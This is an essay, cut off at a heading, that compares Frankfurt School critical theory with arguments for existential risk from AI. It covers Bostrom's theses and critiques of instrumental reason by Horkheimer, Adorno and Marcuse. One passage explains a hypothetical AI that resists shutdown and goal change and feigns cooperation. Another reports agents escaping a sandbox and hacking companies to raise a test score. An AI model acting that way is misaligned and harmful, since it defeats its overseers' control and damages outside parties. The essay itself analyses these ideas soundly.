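# Critical theory's objections to techno-rationalist accounts of AI risk

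## What are critical theory and the techno-rationalist account of AI risk?

Critical theory is a tradition of social theory that began with the Frankfurt School in interwar Germany. Critical theorists criticise a society to help people free themselves from domination, which means being subject to a person's or institution's power that one cannot question or change. People who hold the techno-rationalist account of AI risk think the main danger of artificial intelligence is a powerful optimising system with the wrong goal. They assess this danger by its probability and expected value (how bad an outcome would be, multiplied by how likely it is), and they look for a remedy mainly in technical work on the systems themselves.

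Critical theory and the techno-rationalist account of AI risk developed with little contact, and their proponents now meet mostly as opponents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), more than 30,000 people signed the letter, and a group of researchers who also worked to reduce AI's harms attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. Bristow and colleagues count critical theory among the roots of that group's field, along with research on biased algorithms and the social study of science.

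### The Frankfurt School

The Institute for Social Research opened in Frankfurt in 1923 with money from Felix Weil, a wealthy young Marxist. The philosopher Max Horkheimer became its director in 1930 and soon set out a programme that combined philosophy with psychology, political economy and the study of culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) explains that its members wanted to understand why German workers were about to embrace fascism, when Marx had expected industrial workers to overturn capitalism. They added Freud's psychology to Marx, along with the sociologist Max Weber's account of how bureaucracy and means-end calculation spread through modern life. They also took the idea of reification from the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, which means treating something people have made, such as a market, as if it were a fact of nature.

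Most of the first members were Jewish. Horkheimer had already moved the Institute to Geneva when the Nazis closed it, and in 1934 he re-established it at Columbia University in New York. In 1941 he moved to Los Angeles with Theodor W. Adorno and the economist Friedrich Pollock. While in exile, Horkheimer and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), in which they argue that instrumental reason, reasoning about the best means to an end without questioning the end itself, brings domination with it. All three returned to Germany after the war and rebuilt the Institute there, while Herbert Marcuse stayed in the United States.

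Historians usually sort the school by generation. Horkheimer, Adorno, Marcuse, Walter Benjamin and Erich Fromm belong to the first. Jürgen Habermas, who took over Horkheimer's chair in 1964, led the second. He died on 14 March 2026 at the age of 96 (Moulson, 2026, *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*). Axel Honneth, Seyla Benhabib and Nancy Fraser are leading names in the third. The word "school" overstates how much these thinkers agreed, since they differed about method and about whether their predecessors' changes of direction were progress. "Critical theory" is also used more broadly to include feminist, critical race and postcolonial theory. Much of the criticism of the AI industry comes from these wider traditions, and these critics need not accept any particular claim of Adorno's.

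Horkheimer gave critical theory its usual definition in a 1937 essay, "Traditional and Critical Theory". A traditional theorist takes the existing social order as given and studies it as a physicist studies matter, collecting facts and looking for regularities. Horkheimer saw some value in such research, but objected that the researcher overlooks where the categories came from and whom they serve. An economist who measures how employment responds to wages may get the number right and still give the impression that a labour market is a natural phenomenon beyond human control. A critical theorist would also ask how that market came about, who gains from it and whether people could arrange things differently. Horkheimer wanted the answers to help bring about the "abolition of social injustice".

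A critic who condemns a society needs a standard to judge it by, and an opponent may suspect that the standard is only the critic's taste. Frankfurt theorists try to avoid this by taking the standard from the society itself, a method called immanent critique. The critic starts with a promise the society makes to its members, such as that all of them are free and equal, and then gives evidence that its institutions regularly break it. The hard step is showing that an institution depends on breaking the promise. Marx, for example, argued that workers under wage labour are free to refuse any particular employer but must accept some employer or go hungry, and that the system would not run if they had a third option. If the argument works, the society can keep its promise only by changing the institution.

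The method gives critics little to work with when a society's promises are themselves bad, and defenders can always reply that a broken promise is an accident that ordinary reform will fix. The method does explain what critical theorists mean by ideology, which is a belief that helps keep an unjust order in place, often without its holders knowing it. Calling a belief ideology therefore does not imply that anyone is lying. Critics who apply the method to AI risk take people who promise to protect all of humanity at their word, and examine whether those people's institutions and way of reasoning could fulfil that promise.

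### Existential risk and the paperclip maximiser

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide AI risks, traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and, among scientists, to Alan Turing in 1951. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the problem as making sure that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good added the possibility that a machine could keep improving itself until nobody could control it.

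The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this fear its current vocabulary. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten, how badly, and with what probability. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore also covers a humanity that survives but stays stuck forever. For Bostrom, one way of being stuck is never to reach "posthumanity", a society of beings with much longer lives and greater powers than ours. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, in his view, but it would not count because humanity as a whole could recover from it.

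Probability here means the best estimate available at the time, which can be above zero even when there is no real danger. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as the first man-made existential risk because those who ran it could not yet rule this out.

In his 2002 list, Bostrom roughly ranked sudden catastrophes by likelihood and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked.

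*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses two theses to explain why a highly intelligent machine might do something that seems stupid. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any degree of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis depends heavily on its definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom leaves open whether a fully rational being would need something more. Philosophers dispute the thesis, and critical theorists find the definition revealing for reasons of their own. Even if the thesis is true, it is only a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't make it easy for engineers to give a machine whichever goal they like.

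The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. The standard illustration is a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice towards anyone, but it would make fewer paperclips if people switched it off or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It could also use any matter it obtained, including the matter in human bodies. Such a system might behave well for years while cooperating with people produced the most paperclips, then turn against them once it no longer did.

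A more modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom imagines a system whose task is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to count them again and again, since each count makes it slightly more certain of success and sacrifices nothing it cares about. Popular versions of the argument tend to omit its limits. Bostrom claims only that these tendencies hold across a wide range of goals and situations, and he grants that an agent may have less reason to gather resources if they are hard to obtain or if it faces rivals as strong as itself.

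### The argument in five premises

Bostrom's theses are steps in a longer argument, which its defenders have put in many different ways. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on the argument for the AI company Mechanize, complained that there is "no standard argument to respond to". There is no canonical text, certainly. Still, most versions need something like these premises:

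- (P1) People can build AI that is much more capable than they are.
- (P2) High capability does not guarantee good goals.
- (P3) Most goals give an AI system reason to seek power and to resist correction.
- (P4) We cannot yet reliably give such systems the goals we intend.
- (P5) One failure could be irreversible.

The conclusion is that building such AI under present conditions carries an existential risk. How large a risk, the premises leave open.

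P2 contributes less to the argument than P3. P2, which is orthogonality in everyday words, says only that nobody can count on a very intelligent machine being kind. P3 makes a wrong goal dangerous, when it might otherwise have been merely useless. "Most goals" is stronger than Bostrom's "wide range of final goals", but the argument probably still works with the weaker wording as long as P4 holds, because builders who cannot reliably instil a goal also cannot be sure that they have instilled one of the harmless exceptions.

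P1 and P4 are the premises that new evidence can shift. Bristow and colleagues thought the two sides disagreed most deeply over the chance of AI that nobody can control, which the critics put close to zero for the foreseeable future. Some critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", a description that has aged badly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. The agents pursued a narrow target by means that their makers did not want, which is fairly direct evidence for P4 and for the part of P3 about unwanted means. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems would seriously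 resist correction, and since the company could stop and reassess, it does not bear on P5.

P5 sets this danger apart from the ordinary risks of technology. Societies learned to handle cars and poisons by trial and error, but Bostrom points out that no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. Advocates of the argument therefore rely on foresight and estimated probabilities, which they can't check against past cases. Some advocates also count the future generations who would never live, which makes the stakes far larger.

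Many popular versions begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI at an ever faster pace. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats the explosion as the first step, leading to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He is sceptical of that year's warnings, mainly the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The five premises do not require an explosion. AI that overtook people slowly would also satisfy P1, though a fast transition would leave less time to notice a mistake and would make P5 more worrying. Refuting the explosion would therefore show that the danger is less urgent, but would leave most of the argument unanswered.

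The word "we" in P4 especially interests a critical theorist. It might mean a company, a government or humanity, and the argument works the same way whichever it means.

### Who holds the account

The name "techno-rationalist" comes from the critics. The people they apply it to would more likely say that they work on AI safety, or on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. The name is also easy to confuse with the rationalist community, whose members call themselves rationalists. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded that community and co-founded its online forum, LessWrong, where people try to understand and correct the biases in their own thinking. Two organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area are close to the community. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches its techniques, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute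 works on AI safety. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* describes the community as having blurry borders and a large overlap with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and group rationalism and effective altruism with five other outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, the wish to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the key one. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It has some use as a rough guide to how these circles are related, because they overlap and have had real influence. The magazine Arc recounts how Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who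 then invested $2.25 million in the company. But the label does not accurately describe what everyone worried about AI believes.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the clearest counterexamples. Both did foundational work on the neural networks behind today's AI, both have warned that AI could escape human control, and neither came to that view as a member of the rationalist community. Hinton left Google in 2023 over his concerns about where the technology was heading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also takes the danger seriously, but *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Turing and Wiener wrote half a century before LessWrong existed. An objection to the rationalists' habits and politics may therefore be sound without weakening the five premises.

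The opposing side is not uniform either. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the public debate among three groups: people who fear existential catastrophe, critical scholars who prioritize present harm and inequality, and accelerationists, who want AI developed without restraint. On regulation, the critical scholars are often closer to those who fear catastrophe than either group readily acknowledges, and Bristow and colleagues found that the two support many of the same policies. Much of the debate has taken place in interviews, open letters and social media posts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any rigorous, systematic scholarly work arguing against existential-risk thinking, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon among the few exceptions.

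By late 2026 the concern was common among people who build AI. In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, as did Amodei. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI research, a more cautious request than asking for a slowdown. Amodei did ask for a slowdown that autumn. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI may be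 used to improve AI. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

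## Why did the Frankfurt School see domination in instrumental reason?

The Frankfurt School took the idea that reason deals only with means largely from Max Weber, who sorted human actions partly by what makes them rational. An action is instrumentally rational when a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another, as a factory owner does in moving production to wherever wages are lowest. It is value-rational when the person believes it is right in itself, whatever the consequences, as when a pacifist refuses to fight knowing that the refusal will save nobody. Henry Pickford quotes Weber's definitions in *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), a special issue of the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory for the book's anniversary. Weber adds that the more unconditionally people devote themselves to a value, the less they think about consequences.

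Weber thought that belief in a morally ordered world faded as calculation spread through modern life, a process he called disenchantment. He did not think reason could reverse it, because he held that reason cannot choose between ultimate values. A pacifist may live consistently by pacifism, but Weber has no argument that the pacifist's value is better than the soldier's. In a note in *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) complained that Weber recognised no rationality "by which man can discriminate one end from another". Horkheimer wanted a kind of reason that could establish whether the pacifist or the soldier was right, which Weber's value rationality could not do.

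### Horkheimer's argument

Horkheimer begins with what ordinary people say when asked what reason is. After some embarrassment, they say that reasonable things are useful, and that a reasonable person can work out what is useful. He calls this subjective reason, and he thinks it comes down to working out what is probable and choosing means to a given end. Bostrom defined intelligence very similarly sixty-five years later.

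Horkheimer contrasts instrumental reason with objective reason, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. These philosophers thought that the world had a rational order and that human purposes had a place in it. One could therefore ask whether a person's aims fitted that order and expect a true answer. They treated working out the means to an end as a small part of what reason does.

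Horkheimer argued that philosophers undermined this older view by using reason to attack superstition. They showed that gods and spirits were human inventions, but the same argument applies to justice and the highest good, which nobody can observe or measure either. By the 1940s, he thought, the average intellectual accepted no authority but science, and no scientist could verify that freedom is better than oppression, so the claim had come to sound as meaningless as saying that "an egg is better than milk".

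If reason only selects means, people can still argue rationally about whether to build a road or a railway, because both serve a further aim, such as getting to work. They can't argue in the same way about final aims, which become matters of "choice and predilection". Something other than reason must then decide which aims a society pursues, and Horkheimer thinks it will be the strongest of the competing interests. He uses democracy as an example. In the free-market period, many people accepted human rights as a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups later find that a dictatorship would suit them better, and they have a real chance of success, "no objection founded on reason can be opposed to their action". Others could warn them that the plan might backfire, but calling it wrong would not give them a reason to stop.

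The early steps of Horkheimer's argument hold if one grants his starting assumption, but the step to his conclusion about power is weaker. If ends are matters of taste, nobody can refute would-be dictators, but they can still lose. People who prefer freedom can organise, vote and fight for it, and many tyrants have lost to opponents who never refuted them. Horkheimer also has to claim that power is unequal enough for a few groups' preferences to prevail when argument can't settle which ends to pursue. That hardly seemed to need defending in 1947, but it is an empirical claim, and truer of some societies than of others.

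A more basic difficulty is that Horkheimer describes a harmful consequence of believing that ends are beyond reason, which does not show that the belief is false. He tries to show that it is with the example of Bertrand Russell, who held that ethical judgments are neither true nor false but still called some actions horrible. Horkheimer credits him with "the courage of inconsistency" because, in Horkheimer's view, a consistent Russell would have had to admit that no action is really horrible. But Russell could reasonably reply that a person can detest cruelty, and spend a lifetime fighting it, without thinking it is a fact that cruelty is horrible.

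The argument so far is only that people who reason solely about means have no defence against domination. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno made the stronger claim that such reasoning is itself part of domination, and has been since long before modern capitalism.

### Mastering nature, other people and oneself

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) use "enlightenment" for the whole advance of thought, from ancient myth to modern physics. They write that its aim was always to free people from fear by making them masters, yet "the wholly enlightened earth is radiant with triumphant calamity". They take Francis Bacon as its spokesman. Bacon hoped that the systematic study of nature would give humanity a power that kings could neither buy nor command, but they point out that factory owners and armies acquired it easily.

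Horkheimer and Adorno sum up the argument of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in two theses: myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to myth. Myth was an early attempt at control, because storytellers who named the gods of wind and sea were already trying to explain and influence these forces. Enlightenment becomes mythical again through reification, when people treat the laws of the market, or any current state of affairs, as a fate that nobody can question.

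The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) separates three kinds of domination in Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*: of other people, of external nature, and of one's own impulses. In rough outline, power over nature brings power over people because controlling nature on any scale takes organised labour, in which some people give orders and others carry them out. A ruler who orders a marsh drained can think of it as a quantity of land because others do the digging. Horkheimer and Adorno believe that abstract thought itself depends on this distance from things, which a ruler gains "by means of the ruled". The labourers have to learn to keep working when they would rather stop, and the ruler needs a similar restraint, since anyone who plans years ahead must hold back present wishes. Here Horkheimer and Adorno rely on Freud, who thought that a stable self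 forms by suppressing drives.

On this account, such domination defeats its own purpose. People sought to control nature in order to survive and be happy, but ended up treating their own wishes as one more resource to manage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* describes the end point as a drive for self-preservation that has lost any idea of why the self matters. A small example would be someone who gives up friends, sleep and music for a secure future, and then has no idea what to do with it.

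The episode of the Sirens in Homer's *Odyssey* illustrates all three kinds of domination. The Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors steer towards them and die. Odysseus wants to hear the song and live, so he plugs his rowers' ears with wax, orders them to row with all their might, and has them tie him to the mast. In the passage, reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, the rowers stand for workers, who "must look ahead with alert concentration" and ignore whatever lies to one side. Odysseus stands for the landowner, "who has others to work for him". He can listen but can't act on what he hears, and his bonds tighten as the temptation grows.

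Odysseus's plan defeats nature, because the Sirens' song no longer kills anyone. It depends on command, since the rowers supply the strength and hear nothing. It also requires Odysseus to give up his freedom while he enjoys the song. First Things' *Odysseus and Dialectics of Environment* treats the scene as a symbol of free aesthetic pleasure on one side and capitalist labour on the other, which gives too little weight to the ropes that bind him. Like a concert audience, he listens without moving, and the music changes nothing.

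Economists and philosophers often use Odysseus's encounter with the Sirens as a model of good planning, and by their standard he did well, because the whole ship got past alive. Horkheimer and Adorno need not deny this. They object to the sacrifices the plan required and to who had to make them. But Homer's version is less one-sided than theirs. Odysseus first tells the crew about the danger, because he says it isn't right for only one or two of them to know. He adds that the goddess Circe told him alone to listen, though she had only said that he could if he liked. The rowers therefore accepted the wax after a slightly dishonest briefing from a king they could not replace.

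If domination means power that one cannot question or change, Odysseus's kingship is a much more serious case of it than the wax in his crew's ears. Mastering nature takes coordination and self-control, and the scene illustrates how these turn into domination when one man commands the ship. It gives no reason to think they always must, since a crew that drew lots for the place at the mast would also have got past the Sirens.

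### Identity thinking

Adorno thought this domination grew out of "identity thinking", the habit of treating a thing as nothing more than the concept or measure applied to it. He developed the idea most fully in *Negative Dialectics* (1966), but *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, his earlier book with Horkheimer, already illustrates it by contrasting ancient sacrifice with laboratory science. A lamb could be sacrificed in place of a firstborn child, but it still mattered which lamb the priest chose, because the choice made that animal sacred. To an experimenter, a rabbit is a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. Trade has the same effect on a larger scale. Market society "makes dissimilar things comparable by reducing them to abstract quantities", so an hour of nursing and a crate of oranges can count as equal.

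In 1944, when hardly anyone had seen an electronic computer, Horkheimer and Adorno argued that mathematics was turning thought in general into an automatic process. They wrote that such thinking imitates the machine, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine". For example, once a physicist writes *x* for something unknown, it already counts as a familiar sort of thing, a quantity, whatever its value proves to be.

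Adorno accepted that all thinking uses concepts, but he thought it a mistake to suppose that a concept captures everything about the thing it describes. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalist community, illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The Dialectical Imagination*, the historian Martin Jay's study of the school. He gives the example of someone who believes that all lawyers are useless and slimy, and then reads a detailed novel about one lawyer's life. The novel doesn't prove that the stereotype is broadly wrong, but the reader learns how much it leaves out.

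Identity thinking becomes a political matter when institutions use a measure to decide what happens to people. A benefits office might score applicants from 1 to 100 and treat everyone who scores 60 alike. Applicants can dispute the arithmetic, but they have no formal way to object to what the score leaves out. Officials who invented the score a year ago now treat it as a fact about the applicant.

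Horkheimer and Adorno knew that abstraction had also done people some good. They call it a "blessing" that birth does not matter in the market, and they grant that treating people as equivalent removed some of the injustice of direct personal rule. But they thought it also put pressure on everyone to become the same. A defender of scores could add that an applicant who faces a prejudiced official may well prefer to be judged by a number.

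### Marcuse on efficiency

In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) examines what happens when a whole society judges by efficiency. He begins with the individualists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who used reason to challenge authority. They held that a rational person accepted only standards that free thinking could justify. Industrial competition then destroyed the independence this required. The most mechanised firms beat their smaller rivals, independent producers became employees, and being rational came to mean performing well by somebody else's standards. The efficient person was free only to pick the best means to "a goal which he did not set".

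Marcuse gives the example of a motorist who plans a long journey from a highway map. Signs tell him what to do and even point out the scenery, and there is parking where the view is best. Giant advertisements tell him when to stop for a drink. Marcuse admits that all this is for the driver's safety and comfort, and that others have done the thinking for him "perhaps for the better". That makes the arrangement hard to oppose, because the driver meets only good advice, never a force he could resist, and he would look like a crank if he insisted on ignoring it.

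Most readers will find the motorist's situation tolerable, but the same essay has a stronger case in scientific management, the engineer Frederick Taylor's method of studying and standardising factory work. Taylor promised to replace force and opinion with "the government of fact and law". When workers protested, a code of scientific laws would settle the matter, regardless of either side's opinion. But workers and owners have opposed interests in how fast people should work and who should keep the extra profit. An engineer with a stopwatch can find the fastest way to load iron onto a railway wagon, but can't show by timing the work that people ought to do it that way. Once managers present that decision as a technical finding, workers who object seem to be disputing scientific findings.

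Taylor's method is the clearest illustration of Marcuse's claim that technical efficiency already has political content. Work is always efficient for some purpose, and talk of efficiency makes it easy to forget that somebody chose that purpose.

In 1941 Herbert Marcuse still thought that "technics by itself can promote authoritarianism as well as liberty". His position had hardened by *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), where he wrote that "technological rationality has become political rationality" and described industrial society as a project that organises nature as "the mere stuff of domination". He argued that this society's productivity keeps it stable, because people whose lives grow more comfortable every year have little reason to want a different one.

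Marcuse added that many of the wants this society satisfies are false needs, which powerful interests impose on people and which keep toil and injustice going. Alexander illustrates the idea by supposing that productivity rose tenfold between 1850 and 1950. People could then have chosen to work a tenth as hard. Instead they kept working and bought more, and Marcuse blamed advertisers for inventing new desires. But workers did take a good part of the gain as free time, often because their unions fought for it. The working week in American factories fell from more than sixty hours to about forty over that century.

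It is also unclear who decides which needs are false. Marcuse answered that people must decide for themselves, but only once they are free to do so. This makes the theory very hard to test, since he can always reply that a contented consumer is not free yet. His point about Taylor does not depend on the idea of false needs and is stronger without it.

Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds two views of technology in Marcuse. In one, technical progress can benefit everybody once people free it from the demands of capitalism. In the other, technical reason suits domination "essentially, in itself", whatever the economic system. Readers of Horkheimer and Adorno also disagree about whether the domination comes from capitalism or from technical reason itself.

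### Is the fault in reason or in society?

According to *Redeeming Reason*, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* holds that people dominated one another first, and that their reasoning took on the shape such a society required. Many readers take the book to describe the opposite order, in which human beings cannot avoid dominating nature, this corrupts their reason, and social domination follows. The first reading has good textual support. Horkheimer wrote in *Eclipse of Reason* that the human greed for power over nature comes from "the structure of society" and does not arise directly from human nature. If he was right, people who ended domination could reason differently. The Institute for Social Ecology looks to social solidarity for the cure.

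The opposite reading also has good textual support. In the preface to their book, Horkheimer and Adorno describe a tendency towards self-destruction as "inherent in rationality from the first". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horkheimer blamed suffering in the 1930s on an irrational society that better organisation could put right, but in the 1940s he cast doubt on rationality itself. Even *Redeeming Reason* concedes that the book is "flatly self-contradictory on several crucial questions" and that its own interpretation is one-sided.

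Pickford's 2025 article is partly a reply to Habermas, who charged Horkheimer and Adorno with using reason to condemn all reason. Pickford answers that they see instrumental reason as a reduced form of a larger capacity, which he explains with a distinction from Aristotle. Some activities, such as slimming, finish when they reach their result, while others, such as being healthy, continue indefinitely and include eating well and exercising. Pickford suggests that instrumental reasoning suits activities that finish, while living well, or living together in freedom, belongs with the ones that continue. In a society that recognises only finite tasks, people would still be able to think about what the tasks are for, but would have little chance to do so. He offers this as a sketch, and Horkheimer and Adorno seldom discuss Aristotle and never put the point in these terms.

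Axel Honneth, as Pickford explains in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory, reads *Dialectic of Enlightenment* as a redescription of society rather than a proof. On his reading, the book uses stories and deliberate exaggeration to present familiar facts in a new way, until readers come to see their own society as sick. It therefore hardly contradicts itself by arguing against argument. But Honneth admits that the book doesn't prove society is as it describes, and that its truth depends on whether people one day accept the description. That is a serious concession for anyone who wants to cite the book as evidence that calculation causes domination.

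The reading that attributes the fault to society is easier to defend, because it allows for the crew that draws lots. But Horkheimer and Adorno trace the elements of capitalism back to Odysseus. If every society since Homer has depended on domination, nobody can point to an example of the healthier reason that better conditions are supposed to produce, which makes it hard to tell a fault with social causes from a permanent one.

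### Does the school have a standard of its own?

Alexander's main objection is that the school offers no alternative. It condemns modern society for losing "substantive reason", his term for the ability to work out what is truly valuable, which is roughly Horkheimer's objective reason. Yet its members seem happier attacking other people's lack of a unified morality than developing one. He suspects that they were relying all along on Hegel's view that history is moving towards a final state without contradictions, and that the good is whatever that state turns out to be. Readers who don't believe this have no reason to look down on ordinary reform, and "trying to improve things normally through human reason and human effort" seems the obvious course.

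This account is only partly right about Horkheimer. In his inaugural lecture of 1931, he criticised Hegel for making sense of people's suffering by fitting it into a grand plan. His own starting point was that people suffer and want to be happy, which he considered "a natural fact requiring no justification". Late in life he held that nobody can say positively what the good is, but that people can try to abolish evil. That standard is usable, just as doctors can treat cholera without a theory of perfect health. Immanent critique, which holds a society to promises it has already made, offers another standard that does not depend on Hegel's end of history.

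Horkheimer could also reply that ordinary reformers need some idea of what counts as an improvement. If their answer is economic growth, he could ask what growth is good for, and a person who reasons only about means will eventually have no answer.

Even so, Alexander has found a real fault. Horkheimer wanted an objection to dictatorship founded on reason. Pointing out that people suffer under dictators is not enough, because a dictator's backers can agree that others will suffer and not care. Horkheimer takes his own end as given, which is what he accuses subjective reasoners of doing. He did not want to go back to Plato either. He hoped that subjective and objective reason would correct each other, but never properly explained how.

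If nobody can give ultimate ends a rational foundation, then what Horkheimer called the eclipse of reason was more a discovery of reason's limits than a loss. He would still be right to warn that a brilliant plan is no evidence that its purpose is good. People can accept that warning without accepting any of the Frankfurt School's other beliefs, and many of the school's opponents already do.

### Did Nazism grow out of the Enlightenment?

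Horkheimer and Adorno wanted to explain why humanity was sinking into barbarism "instead of entering a truly human state", and they were thinking mainly of fascism. Defenders of the Enlightenment object that they were wrong to blame the Enlightenment for it. The Nazis despised universal rights, exalted myth and authority, and distorted evidence to fit their racial doctrine. They used modern technology while rejecting the values that had developed alongside it. Massacre and conquest are also far older than modern science, and most liberal democracies today have less poverty and fight fewer wars than earlier societies did. On this view, the remedy for fanaticism is more Enlightenment, meaning more willingness to revise beliefs and stronger protection for everyone's rights.

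Sympathetic readers reply that Horkheimer and Adorno never called the Nazis faithful heirs of Enlightenment ideals. In their preface, the two affirm that freedom in society is "inseparable from enlightenment thinking". They worried that a society could keep its technical skill while losing its moral aims, and that modern forms of organisation might make this easier. Marcuse's essay fits that reading well. He called the Third Reich a form of "technocracy", in which officials planned propaganda, labour and the training of the young for maximum efficiency.

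The reply holds for only part of the book. Horkheimer and Adorno also wrote that "Enlightenment is totalitarian". They traced the irrationality of anti-Semitism to "the nature of the dominant reason", and they described the horde of the Hitler Youth as "the triumph of repressive égalité" rather than a relapse into an older barbarism. These are claims about where fascism came from, and the historical evidence does not favour them. Britain and the United States were at least as industrial and commercial as Germany, so if calculating reason led to fascism, they should have been at least as likely to become fascist. Defeat in the First World War, the Depression and a fragile republic explain the difference much better. Later historians also cast doubt on Marcuse's picture of an efficient Reich, finding rival agencies with overlapping powers and constant infighting. The regime also drove out many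 of Germany's best physicists because they were Jewish, which is hard to reconcile with technocracy.

Falling rates of war and poverty don't refute the weaker claim that modern organisation makes it easier to separate skill from conscience, because that claim concerns what a bureaucracy can do once the wrong people control it. The clerk who drew up timetables for the deportation trains could do so without hating anyone, as long as he was good at the work and regarded the passengers as someone else's responsibility. To investigate whether modern institutions encourage that attitude or merely fail to prevent it, researchers could compare organisations whose staff can refuse an order or expose it with those whose staff cannot.

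## How did Habermas, Feenberg and Weizenbaum change the critique?

Horkheimer and Adorno never explained when calculation is harmless and when it becomes domination. Jürgen Habermas, who worked with them in the 1950s until Horkheimer found him too radical, tried to distinguish the two. He argued that instrumental reasoning is harmless when people use it to build a bridge or forecast a flood, but harmful when it replaces agreement among the people it affects. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse's, applied the critique to the design of machines, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied it to artificial intelligence.

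### Using reason to condemn reason

In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Habermas accused Horkheimer and Adorno of a performative contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the act of making it, such as saying aloud "I am not speaking." Horkheimer and Adorno use evidence and arguments to claim that reason has become an instrument of domination. If that is true of all reason, it is also true of their arguments, and readers have no more cause to trust them than to trust propaganda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas thought they needed to leave "at least one rational criterion intact" to explain how all the others had become corrupt.

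The charge does not show that their conclusion is false. Every argument might be a disguised use of power, even if nobody could argue for this without undermining their own argument. But a theory that nobody can have good reason to believe is little help to people trying to free themselves.

The philosopher Amy Allen defends the book by reading it as a warning that reason is always partly entangled with power. This is weaker than the claim that reason is nothing but power, and a person can argue for it without contradiction. A doctor, for instance, can use medical evidence to show that gifts from drug companies distort what doctors prescribe. She can consistently use medical judgment to criticise medical judgment because she doesn't claim that all of it is worthless. The preface supports Allen's reading, since Horkheimer and Adorno say there that they want to prepare a positive idea of enlightenment.

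I think Allen's defence succeeds against the charge of contradiction, though it somewhat weakens the book's more sweeping sentences. It answers Habermas's underlying complaint less well. The doctor can compare colleagues who took gifts with colleagues who didn't, so her readers learn which prescriptions to distrust. Horkheimer and Adorno make their readers suspicious of reasoning in general but don't show them how to tell better reasoning from worse.

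### Habermas on reaching agreement

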